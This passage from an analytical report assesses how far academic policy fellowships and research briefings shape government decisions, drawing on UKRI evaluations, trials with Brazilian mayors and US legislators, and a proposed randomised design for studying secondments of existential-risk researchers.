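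It is also possible that officials have heard the argument and rejected it, in which case more conversations would achieve much less than Segerie hopes. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* suggests treating officials' level of interest as fixed and looking for policies that reduce AI risks while genuinely serving other goals. For example, support for AI in vaccine development appeals to a government that wants economic growth and could also help against an engineered pandemic. Sundaram and Marcoci were in much the same position in their departments.

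A professional advocate who otherwise agreed with Segerie thought it would be very hard to change policymakers' beliefs while voters and donors wanted something else. The advocate cited a Social Change Lab trial of about 3,500 people, in which extinction was the AI harm that resonated least. Reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. The result is consistent with the view of the interviewee who preferred to talk about tail risks, though the trial did not test officials.

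Segerie declares an interest, since CeSIA does the kind of work the essay recommends that donors fund. The case for more conversations is still plausible, and if it is right, secondments should be unusually effective. Segerie stresses that one meeting changes almost nothing and that people need to hear a message repeatedly, from several sources. A policy fellow sees the same officials every week for a year. But the fellow is there to answer the host team's questions and may have few chances to bring up human extinction.

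### How the two accounts differ

Researchers and officials both recommend plain language, an early start and close work with a few committed people. They differ more on why good advice fails. CSER's staff point to skill and access, which researchers can improve by bringing the right document to the right person at the right time. The people Nathan and Hyams interviewed point to budgets, rival agencies and overworked lawmakers, obstacles that would remain even if every researcher followed CSER's guide perfectly. Segerie is closer to CSER and sees officials' ignorance as the main obstacle, but wants advocates to name the worst risks openly, while CSER's guide recommends fitting the message to the audience.

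Researchers will tend to overestimate their own influence on policy, and officials may underestimate it, because each group sees only part of the process. A researcher remembers writing a memo and later sees a policy that resembles it, but does not see the 20 other memos in the official's inbox. The official knows about the other memos but may have forgotten which one an idea came from, or may never have known that a colleague took it from a workshop.

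Researchers have incentives to claim influence on policy, because universities earn money from impact, think tanks need donors, and policy fellows have to report key impacts to their departments. CSER built its guide around six engagements it considered successful, so the guide cannot show whether failed ones used the same methods. Officials gain nothing by admitting that an outsider wrote their policy. But they have a reason to be polite to an academic who is interviewing them, so they may praise research in general without saying much about any particular decision.

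Testimony deserves more trust when it goes against the speaker's interest. Hilton had worked on the parliamentary group for years but still lowered its scores. Several of the policymakers said the arrangements they helped run would not cope with a crisis. By this standard, the university's claim about CSER's effect on governments around the world deserves the least trust, because it serves the university's own interest.

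Interviewers could correct for some of this by starting with a decision instead of a researcher. They would first ask the officials who made the decision what had shaped their thinking, without naming any researchers, and then ask researchers what they had contributed. If a Foreign Office official and a former fellow independently described the same two-page note, that would be stronger evidence of influence than a testimonial requested by the fellow's university.

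## Evaluations of academic fellowships in government

UKRI has paid for two evaluations of its Policy Fellowships, each covering a whole cohort. Both teams of evaluators judged the scheme a success, mainly because of what fellows learned and whom they met. They had much less to report about what governments did differently as a result.

### How the evaluators worked

Morris and Tofts, of University College London (UCL), evaluated the 2023 round, in which Sundaram and Marcoci won their fellowships. UKRI published the results in July 2026. The evaluators held nine focus groups with 32 of the 47 fellows, and seven with 21 officials from 15 host organisations. They also interviewed 13 people from research funders and similar bodies, five senior university leaders and four fellows from the 2021 pilot. Finally, they analysed the reports that 73 fellows from both rounds had filed on Researchfish,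 the online system in which researchers tell UKRI what their grants achieved.

*Stepping Out* (Flinders and Benson-Egglenton, 2024) evaluated the pilot using interviews with 18 fellows and 11 host officials. ESRC had first tried two online surveys, but the more successful one drew replies from only nine fellows and two hosts.

| | 2021 pilot | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|
| Posts advertised | 25 | 49 |
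| Applications | 96 | 153 |
| Applications per post | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Fellows, by different counts | 24 or 26 | 44 or 47 |
| Fellows who spoke to the evaluators | 18 | 32 |
| Fellows who extended their secondments | 7 | Close to three quarters |

Counts of fellows in ESRC's pilot range from 24 to 26, depending on who is included. ESRC had 24, including two data science fellows from a separate call. The Arts and Humanities Research Council placed two more through a parallel scheme, and they trained with the others, bringing the total to 26. The evaluators invited 25 because one fellow had left academia. Morris and Tofts give 24 in their list of host organisations, but their total of 73 is correct only if it counts 26 from the pilot and 47 from 2023.

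For 2023, UKRI gave 35 applicants their first choice of post and matched another 12 to different posts, a total of 47. The figure of 44 comes from Clare Hall's announcement in October 2023. UKRI may have confirmed the last three fellows after that, but neither source explains the difference.

### Skills, networks and host teams

Fellows in both rounds talked most readily about their own development. They learned how a minister's question moves through a department, when evidence arrives too late to matter, and how to write for people with little time. One host said academics' drafts were "extremely long and technical" and that officials had to get the academics used to plainer language.

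Several pilot fellows had not realised how much research the government does itself. One 2023 fellow found officials' standards so high that they hardly needed advice on what makes good evidence. This may reflect where the fellows were placed. In central government, the vast majority worked on technical projects with analysts, the officials who supply evidence, rather than in policy teams. Many analysts are former academics, so fellows settle in easily, but fellows working with analysts have less chance to add an option to a submission. Sundaram's host was also a research unit.

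Morris and Tofts consider relationships the programme's greatest strength. Some fellows brought together officials in the same organisation who did not normally work together. In the pilot, a fellow at the Department for Transport became an adviser on a Foreign Office project because of earlier research.

Many of these contacts did not last. One fellow stayed in touch with the host team for about six months, by which time almost everyone had moved and the organisation was restructuring. Another complained of losing security clearance when the placement ended, along with access to the staff directory that showed who was working on what. As a partial remedy, about 20 of the Foreign Office's former academic fellows meet its research analysts every six months.

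Hosts liked having an expert within reach. One pointed out that a contractor would not have had a government email account, the same access to data or a seat in policy meetings. Another valued a fellow's independence, because the fellow, unlike some of the team, would not just say what the host wanted to hear. One fellow told officials who were weighing two approaches that these were "just two options amongst a whole suite of things you can do". This is close to what Pielke asks of an honest broker, though the only account of it is the fellow's own. The same fellow noticed very experienced officials deferring to academics "just because of a title", which also worried some of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees.

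Some hosts were not satisfied. One thought it "not very useful for the department" to have an academic spend 18 months on their own research. Another team, after practical difficulties with its fellow, considered using consultants instead. One small organisation admitted that its own management had been too weak for it to benefit much from the placement.

Fellows and their line managers sometimes expected different things. One pilot fellow had planned to connect officials with researchers across a subject, but the line manager wanted a report and, the fellow thought, was disappointed. A colleague in the department told the fellow that most of the analytical teams involved had since asked better questions, which was a conceptual outcome rather than the instrumental one the manager was looking for.

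### Changes in policy

Neither evaluation reported how many fellows had changed a policy or practice. Both gave examples instead, so readers cannot tell whether the fellows who changed something were typical.

In the pilot, a fellow who worked on transport said the placement had helped to distribute £400 million of public money for cutting carbon emissions. Another trained a small team in survey sampling and later heard that someone had cited the wider project in a parliamentary debate. The fellow was pleased but added that the contribution had been to the method, a detail that would be lost if only the citation were listed as an achievement.

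Morris and Tofts describe five cases in some detail:

- Fellows helped a department find more robust ways to apply the criteria of a subsidy scheme.
- A fellow helped judge, during a government spending review, which departments' claims had credible evidence behind them.
- Scottish Government economists committed themselves to using a new index of business confidence in official forecasts.
- Another new index, of how well places and workplaces can cope with the move to net zero, informed early action in high-emission industries.
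- A fellow gave officials a shared account of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and what it meant for British nuclear policy.

The nuclear case is the only one close to existential risk. The unnamed fellow said this work had "directly informed" a government review and the recommendations that followed, but did not say what the review recommended. The evidence for the subsidy case comes from a host, while the evidence for the other four comes from the fellows themselves.

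The evaluators asked each focus group of fellows to name a specific way the fellowship had changed policy work or decisions. Some fellows objected that it was too early to say, that the department had already been planning the change, or that too many people had contributed for anyone to claim it. One thought that changes had happened during the fellowship but said, "I was just part of that process". Fellows may also never learn how the people who mattered reacted to their advice. Some finished work had no effect because a spending review or a change of priorities led the department to shelve it, though officials might return to it years later.

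Conceptual outcomes were easier to find. One host described the result as a change in the team's thinking but not a policy change as such. Caplan would have predicted this for large questions, but a change in thinking is also the easiest success to report, because nobody can check it against a document.

Morris and Tofts recommend that future evaluators use contribution analysis, which means tracing how a change came about and looking for evidence of the fellow's part in it, without trying to credit the whole change to one person. This is more realistic, but it also makes failure harder to detect, since nearly everyone who attends the meetings contributes something. Their recommendation that hosts write a summary of outcomes every six months would probably help more, because it would create a record before anyone knew which projects had succeeded.

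### What fellows say in private and in official reports

For three of the 2023 fellows, Morris and Tofts compared what each said in a focus group with what they wrote on Researchfish. In the groups, they described their influence as diffuse, hard to attribute and often too early to judge. On Researchfish they listed data models, business cases and evidence reviews, and wrote about their impact with much more certainty. Several fellows admitted that they adjusted their accounts to suit what the funder expected.

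The evaluators do not regard either version as the true one. They suggest that fellows may tone down their claims among colleagues to avoid overstatement, and amplify them for the funder. Modesty in a focus group could hide a real success, but a fellow who may want another grant has a stronger motive to impress UKRI than to play down an achievement. Three fellows are also a very small sample, and Morris and Tofts do not explain how they chose them or try to measure the exaggeration.

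The comparison matters because both index examples above come from Researchfish. Morris and Tofts found it particularly useful for instrumental outcomes because its entries were often more precise than anything fellows said aloud, but a precise entry may still be unreliable. UKRI publishes such entries in its grants database, where Marcoci reported that officials had widely used advice on estimating likelihoods. Nothing suggests that this claim is untrue, but the differences between Researchfish entries and fellows' spoken accounts are a good reason to ask the department about it.

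Evaluators write for different readers too. "Stepping Out", a report prepared for UKRI, says the pilot "achieved and exceeded its original ambitions". *Understanding the dynamics of research policy fellowships* (Benson-Egglenton and Flinders, 2025), a journal article about the same interviews, points out that ESRC had started with only general aims. It had not specified the outcomes it wanted or how the scheme would produce them, so the evaluators had to devise the criteria for success afterwards. Because the aims were so general, they were easy to exceed. The article also gives more weight to doubts about whether the benefits would last.

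### Delays, turnover and secrecy

A companion article, *Understanding the dynamics of research-policy fellowships* (Flinders and Benson-Egglenton, 2025), identifies nine barriers from the pilot, several of which had received little attention in earlier research. Some of the barriers became worse in 2023.

Close to three quarters of the 2023 fellows, about 35 people, extended their secondments because they had started late. Only seven pilot fellows had needed extensions, some for personal reasons or because a project was going well. In 2023 the fellow, the host, the university and UKRI all had to sign the agreement, and then an amendment if the dates slipped. This paperwork is probably why UKRI later withdrew from the agreements.

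Late starts disrupted universities' plans because colleagues had already agreed to cover the fellows' teaching. The extensions came with no extra money. Many fellows and several hosts wanted the fellowship to last two years instead of 18 months, and Morris and Tofts recommend this. If costs rose in proportion, the same budget would fund about 35 fellows instead of 47.

Part-time work added to the strain because fellows had two inboxes, two calendars and two sets of colleagues. One pilot fellow, who split the week 80:20 between government and university, estimated that the two roles together took 120% or 125% of a full-time job.

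Staff turnover could leave a fellow without anyone who knew what the post was for. A pilot host described a case in which the official who designed the fellowship left, a second managed the fellow for a while before going on long-term leave, and a third did not understand why the fellow had come and had no stake in the project. Such moves are common in government, and Melissa Jogie, a 2023 fellow, helped develop a board game about them, *Churn*, in which players try to make policy through six rounds of reshuffles and shifting priorities.

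The general election of July 2024 increased the turnover and brought in ministers with different aims. Many fellows found that their projects had changed, and some projects stopped altogether, although in Kingdon's theory an election can create an opening for new ideas. Upheaval can still be instructive, and a pilot fellow who had watched several prime ministers come and go called it "a gift".

Secrecy affected both the fellows' careers and the evidence. One 2023 fellow had looked forward to "loads of publications", but the department allowed no conference talks or journal articles from the work, and the fellow described a "lifetime ban" restricting what they could disclose. On paper, the terms for the arms control post were milder. A pilot fellow who had finished in August was still waiting for officials to approve some government reports when the evaluators called the following February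 or March. Other departments were more helpful. From the start, one host set aside a project that could become a journal article.

Universities often added to these problems. A fellow in the pilot expected an academic paper to count for more at the annual review than a government report that was having a large effect. Others feared that 18 months without publications would look like a gap in their careers. This supports Guston's view that secondments go less well when the university gives no credit for the work, although the evaluators did not compare fellows' results at supportive and unsupportive universities.

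At least one department also restricted what evaluators could learn. In the pilot, a fellow declined to take part because the host department would allow only a written response that it had approved. Two officials from one department would comment only in writing. Readers therefore probably learn least about the most secretive teams, where a researcher who studies weapons is most likely to work.

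### Few applicants for specialist posts

The 153 applications in 2023 were spread very unevenly across the 49 posts. Five posts had no applicants and 15 had only one each, so 41% of the posts had no competition. The five most popular posts received 52 applications, a third of the total. Applicants preferred broad economic, health and social subjects to highly specialist or novel ones.

In the pilot, too, some specialist posts drew few applicants. The Foreign Office's non-proliferation post drew four and a Home Office post on cyber crime drew one, while a Scottish Government post on health inequalities drew 12. But a Cabinet Office post on national security, another specialist subject, also drew 12.

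UKRI filled many of the vacant posts by offering them to applicants who had been unsuccessful for other posts. About a quarter of the 2023 fellows got their posts this way. Some fellows enjoyed working outside their subject, and a good statistician can be useful in almost any department, but a post on biological weapons needs someone who understands the biology.

Morris and Tofts do not say how many people applied for either post that the CSER researchers won. If only one or two did, the departments had little choice, and even a department that shared Cremer and Kemp's worry about a narrow community of experts might have found nobody else to appoint. UKRI reported about six applicants per post in 2025, so any shortage has probably eased since.

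### Similar schemes

The UK Parliament piloted its own academic fellowships from 2016 to 2019. Rajiv Prabhakar later interviewed nine of the fellows and four hosts. According to Morris and Tofts, who summarise the study, the academics wanted research impact and career development, while the hosts wanted practical help with immediate work. Parliament has since introduced shared project plans and clearer agreements, but supervision is still inconsistent and funding still has gaps. Parliamentary staff also moved jobs often, so turnover is a problem in Parliament as well as in ministries.

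Benson-Egglenton and Flinders cite Pearl and Gareis's 2020 evaluation of the American Association for the Advancement of Science fellowships as one of the few studies of such schemes, but do not discuss its findings. Akerlof and colleagues studied 174 American fellowships and related programmes and identified a lack of evaluation as one obstacle.

Canadian researchers used LinkedIn and similar sources to track the careers of 87 former fellows from a scheme that places researchers in health organisations. All had jobs, 37% in universities and 29% in the public sector, and about a third combined university work with a job elsewhere. UKRI could do the same cheaply. This would show where fellows go, but many might have found similar jobs without a fellowship.

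The British Academy's mid-career fellowships, which give academics time for research rather than placing them in government, show what universities usually expect from a fellowship. In a survey of 107 former fellows, 84% had published work from the fellowship and 60% had since won promotion. A policy fellow who returns with a confidential briefing has to compete for promotion with academics who have published their work.

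In *The Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE) programme in England*, Mäkelä, Boaz and Oliver (2025) evaluated a programme that combined fellowships with training, events and small grants. They noted at the outset that there was little evidence on what works, how or for whom. According to a guide from the same programme, each fellowship takes university staff an estimated 41 to 124 hours to organise.

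CAPE also arranged for 43 officials to visit universities, where they met nearly 400 academics. For *Quid pro quo?*, McAlary surveyed 50 of the academics, 78% of whom said they had improved their networks. Just over half had no further contact after the meeting, whereas a fellow on secondment sees the same officials from day to day. The academics who replied were perhaps the more enthusiastic ones, so the true share without further contact may be higher.

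In *Policy Fellowship schemes as a vehicle for co-production within the science-policy interface*, De Vito and three other social scientists evaluated their own placements in the Welsh Government during the pilot. They found that fellowships can help academics and officials produce research together, provided both sides are clear early on about what they expect. They also encountered high staff turnover. Their findings agree with the official evaluation, but this is only weak confirmation because they belonged to the cohort it covered.

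### The missing comparison group

Neither evaluation of the UKRI scheme compared host teams with similar teams that had no fellow, which matters because some teams might have changed their policies without one. If, for example, 20 of the 47 host teams had changed a policy on which their fellow advised, but 18 would have changed it anyway after the 2024 election, the fellows would have caused only two of the changes. All 20 fellows could still have truthfully told a focus group that their team changed a policy on which they had advised.

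Morris and Tofts suggest following fellows' careers for up to ten years and comparing them with those of unsuccessful applicants who scored about as well for the same post. This design is sensible, but 20 of the posts in 2023 had at most one applicant, so they had no runner-up. It would also leave out the most specialist posts and measure careers instead of policy. The evaluators could not have learned much from unfilled posts either, since UKRI placed 47 fellows in a round with 49 advertised posts.

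Morris and Tofts also want future evaluators to compare a fellow's value with that of a consultant, an extra analyst or a doctoral student on placement. UPEN (2025), a network of universities that work with policymakers, reports growing interest in such comparisons. The pilot cost just over £2.5 million, or about £104,000 per fellow on the lower count. Neither pair of evaluators estimated what the departments could have bought with the same money.

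Nearly everyone who gave evidence had some stake in the findings. The fellows were judging 18 months of their own work, and many of the hosts had asked for a fellow. Both evaluators of the 2023 round worked at UCL, which supplied seven of the 47 fellows, more than any other university. Morris was on secondment to UCL from the Welsh Government, which hosted three fellows, and Tofts coordinates the university's policy fellowships. Their jobs gave them good reason to know the subject well, but also some reason to view it favourably. However, they published many complaints, which suggests that they were not simply defending the scheme.

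The evaluators did not break down their findings by subject, so they reported no separate result for existential-risk researchers. They also removed names, so readers cannot tell whether Sundaram or Marcoci was among the 32 fellows in the focus groups. The two researchers made up 4% of the cohort, too few to affect the overall findings much. Morris and Tofts finished their report in December 2025, the month Marcoci's grant ended.

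The findings on late starts, lost contacts and publication probably apply to existential-risk researchers as much as to other fellows. The examples of policy change are less useful for judging these researchers' influence, because a department can revise a subsidy scheme within a year, whereas a change to a weapons treaty needs other governments to agree and may come long after the fellow has left.

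## Experiments on whether officials act on research

As of December 2026, no known experiment has randomly assigned existential-risk researchers to government departments. The closest causal evidence comes from trials in which researchers gave officials information about taxes, child welfare or veterans' affairs. Unlike the fellowship evaluations, these trials had comparison groups, but most tested the effect of a briefing or an email rather than of a researcher working alongside officials for a year.

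### Brazilian mayors and a reminder letter

The most direct test of whether research changes policy began at a convention for newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors in late 2016. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). An instructor described trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had increased payment, and handed out a short brief. The other mayors were not invited. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which group a mayor was in phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

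Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session. In the comparison group, 31.7% of respondents said that their municipality used reminders, and Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending raised this figure by 10.3 percentage points. This implies that about 58% of the municipalities whose mayors attended still did not use reminders. Because most of the invited mayors stayed away, the invitations led only about four more municipalities per 100 to use reminders, or roughly 34 of the 881 invited.

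The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. The result probably doesn't come from mayors trying to please the researchers, because finance officials reported almost the same effect. Tax officials' beliefs about the letters also became more accurate, although only mayors had received invitations, so the information must have spread within the municipality. A policy fellow's advice has to spread in the same way if officials are to keep using it after the fellow leaves.

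Hjort and colleagues chose the policy because it was cheap, uncontroversial and within a mayor's power, so ten points is probably near the upper end of what a single briefing can achieve. They also could not rule out that a recommendation without any evidence would have worked as well. If it would have, existential-risk researchers could benefit, since they often have little more than a recommendation to offer.

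### Matching researchers with legislators

Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested a more personal approach on 96 US congressional offices in 2019 (*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*). Project staff asked each office in the treatment group what it needed to know about child and family policy, then arranged meetings with suitable researchers. The comparison offices received publicly available research materials.

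Over the next six months, "23.30% more" of the treated offices than of the untreated ones introduced bills on these subjects that mentioned research. The figure could be in percent or percentage points. About 65% of all the offices introduced such a bill, so if the two groups were equal in size, the shares were 72% of treated offices and 58% of untreated ones if it is in percent, or 77% and 54% if it is in percentage points. Treated offices also rated research 7% more highly as a way to understand issues, but no more highly as a direct basis for decisions. This fits Caplan's expectation that research mostly changes how policymakers think.

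A bill counted as mentioning research even if it only called for a new study, and the trial did not measure whether any of the bills became law. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article by Crowley and Scott in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that behavioural health bills citing scientific evidence were over three times as likely to pass as those that did not. But legislators may take more care over bills that already have a good chance of passing.

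Crowley and Scott point out that embedded fellowships reach only a handful of scientists a year. In the pilot of their own method, a researcher typically gave about six hours (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024, *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*), whereas a UKRI fellow gives the equivalent of at least 9.6 months. If six hours can get research into a bill, a fellowship has to achieve a good deal more to justify the extra time.

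The trial in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) compared 3,034 US state legislators assigned to receive plain-language research briefs by email during the COVID-19 pandemic with 1,016 who were not, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Legislators in the first group wrote 24% more social media posts that referred to research, the project's researchers report in Social Science Space's *connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024), although such posts commit a legislator to very little.

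The political scientist Adam Zelizer came closest to testing an embedded adviser. In the Niskanen Center's *policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes working for a caucus in a southern US state legislature for a couple of years and meeting about 75 legislators. In the experiment reported in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, a staffer for the Veterans Caucus briefed legislators one-to-one on randomly selected veterans' bills, so that Zelizer could compare their positions on those bills with their positions on the rest.

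*Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018, in which a nonpartisan staffer influenced legislators more than professional lobbyists or a passionate advocate did. This supports both secondment and Pielke's idea of the honest broker, but the staffer was both an insider and neutral, so the experiments do not show which mattered. A British policy fellow has some of both advantages, but an existential-risk researcher whom officials regard as a campaigner might lose the advantage of neutrality.

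### How officials weigh evidence

Officials who pay attention to research may still misread it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, about a fifth of them policymakers and the rest researchers or aid agency staff. Participants estimated how much an aid programme would raise school enrolment. They then saw invented study results that were better or worse than they had expected, with wide, narrow or no margins of error, and estimated again.

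Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad. They also seemed to pay too little attention to margins of error, though the evidence for this was weaker. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six typical studies, a participant would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased reader would expect 4.1. The participant's 95% range would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2, or 31% too narrow. Policymakers knew less about the programmes than researchers did but were more confident at the start. The two groups did not differ significantly in their biases, so a seconded academic may bring a team better information but be no better at interpreting new studies.

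Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news in a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, though their estimates were imprecise. About a quarter of the officials did not change their beliefs when they saw a result. The rest considered a study's sample size, but gave it less weight than they should have.

Vivalt and Coville found that people took more notice of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. The sample size for human extinction is zero, and an adviser who says so may convey the uncertainty better than one who gives an estimate with a wide range.

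Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, asked what makes officials recommend a programme. In November 2025, 1,713 people in US local government compared pairs of hypothetical programmes with randomly varied features. They were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Political support, compared with opposition, added 8.9 points, and a good fit with existing processes added 5.4. Evidence from a randomised trial added only 2.2 points compared with evidence from a focus group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

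Large effects also made respondents think that the study was more reliable, even though it was not. These effects persuaded more people when they were expressed as percentage changes than as percentage points. Suppose a measure would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. An advocate can call this a 50% reduction, and an honest broker would also say that it is a reduction of 0.1 percentage points.

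Only 0.7% of the officials Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and those who did chose between hypothetical programmes. A Japanese study, *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa, 2025), compared similar choices with a real trial of 808 people. Paying people to walk added about 1,000 steps a day, while charitable incentives had no measurable effect. In a linked experiment on policy choice, policymakers valued other outcomes as well as extra steps, which helps to explain why governments adopt programmes backed by weak evidence.

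Training may help officials read evidence better. For *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer (2026) randomly assigned 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the UK to a two-hour course on either using evidence or citizens' assemblies. The course on evidence improved politicians' statistical literacy and made them willing to pay more for evidence, but political incentives still limited how they used it. The trial ended in January 2025, and Pereira and Zelizer registered it 18 months later, so the registration cannot show that they chose their measures in advance.

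### Which tested ideas cities adopted

Good evidence may go unused even when a government has asked for it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that grew out of a British government unit. Most of the trials tested new wording for a letter or email, for example to get people to pay their bills on time. City staff had helped design the messages and had already cleared the legal and political obstacles.

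The cities adopted the tested message in 27% of cases. They adopted 30% of the messages with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that had appeared to do harm, so the results made little difference. It mattered far more whether the city was already sending a similar message before the trial. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%) where they had been, but in only six of 52 (12%) where the message was new. Researchers and trial staff had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, and the actual gap was 55.

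Nobody randomised which messages were new, so some other difference between the projects might explain part of the gap. But the gap was just as large when DellaVigna and colleagues compared projects within the same city, which makes inertia the most likely explanation. Cities were also more likely to adopt a message if the employee who had worked on the trial was still there (33% against 19%). City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they put stronger evidence among the least useful options listed.

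This finding probably applies to existential risk better than most, because it is about how organisations work rather than the subject of the research. It matches the government's response to Ord's proposals, which was to extend the time horizon of an existing risk assessment but not to create the independent institute. A fellow may achieve more by adding a paragraph to a department's existing annual document than by designing a new body.

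### Dangers that no trial can measure

All of these studies concern things that governments can try and measure within a few years. A Foreign Office fellow cannot tell ministers that a stronger BTWC cut engineered pandemics by 12%, so the fellow lacks the kind of evidence that most persuaded respondents in Spohn and colleagues' study. Those respondents hardly cared about methods, so the lack of a randomised trial may matter less. The danger is that a fellow will offer a dramatic estimate instead, and that officials will trust it more because it is dramatic.

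Researchers can sometimes test part of a remedy. A department could place disguised orders with DNA suppliers before and after issuing new guidance, and count how many the suppliers catch. The result would show whether screening works, though not how much it lowers the chance of a pandemic. A fellow could present such a result to officials much as the instructor in Brazil presented the findings on reminder letters.

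A treaty or law also needs the agreement of people the fellow never meets. Suppose a fellow raises the chance of Britain backing a useful BTWC proposal by ten percentage points, which is about the effect of the session in Brazil. If the proposal has a 5% chance of winning consensus with Britain's backing and no chance without it, the fellow has raised the chance of a change in the treaty by half a percentage point. On average, it would take 200 such fellowships to produce one change. That might still be good value, but a trial that counted treaty changes would almost certainly find no effect.

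### A trial of secondments

Following near-miss applicants alongside successful ones, as Morris and Tofts propose, would say little about the effect on government, because when one applicant narrowly misses a post, the department usually gets another. Researchers would also have to compare teams that have a fellow with similar teams that do not:

1. UKRI invites departments to propose about twice as many posts as it can fund, and a panel rejects the weak proposals.
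2. UKRI draws lots among the rest. Teams that lose wait two years before they can apply again.
3. Before the draw, every team lists the decisions it expects to make and the options it is considering.
4. Two years later, reviewers with security clearance read the teams' submissions without knowing which teams had a fellow. They count the options, the uses of research and the outside scientists consulted, and publish only the totals.
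5. Other researchers follow the near-miss applicants, to see how many advise government anyway.

The main problem is sample size. The table assumes that 30% of teams without a fellow add a serious new option to their list, and that UKRI funds 50 posts a year, with an equal number of comparison teams. It shows the smallest increase in that share that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance threshold.

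| Yearly rounds | Teams with a fellow | Smallest detectable increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 27 percentage points |
| 2 | 100 | 19 points |
| 4 | 200 | 13 points |
| 7 | 350 | 10 points |

One round could therefore detect a very large effect of fellows on their teams, but it would probably miss an effect the size of the one in Brazil. It would provide almost no evidence about existential-risk researchers, who won two of the posts in 2023. At that rate, seven rounds would include only 14 of them.

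Zelizer's method would get more information from each fellow. A fellow and a host team could list 20 questions of similar urgency and randomly choose ten for the fellow to write briefings on. Reviewers would then compare the team's submissions on the two sets of questions. With 14 fellows, there would be 140 questions in each set, though answers from the same team would tend to resemble each other. Managers would have to keep urgent questions out of the draw. A fellow might also discuss the other ten questions informally with the team, which would make the measured effect too small.

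Drawing lots could also help to test whether existential-risk researchers give different advice from other specialists. When a panel rates an existential-risk researcher and another specialist equally for the same post, UKRI could choose between them at random. Such ties would be rare, so it might take many years to collect enough of them.

These designs would all miss an effect as slow as Meselson's, which came six years after his summer in government, unless the reviewers returned much later. They would also understate the benefit if fellows helped the comparison teams, as the transport fellow who advised a Foreign Office project might have done. UKRI would be wise to commit to several rounds before it sees any results, because the policymakers in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* accepted evidence that a widely used programme did not work but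 then wanted fewer experiments.
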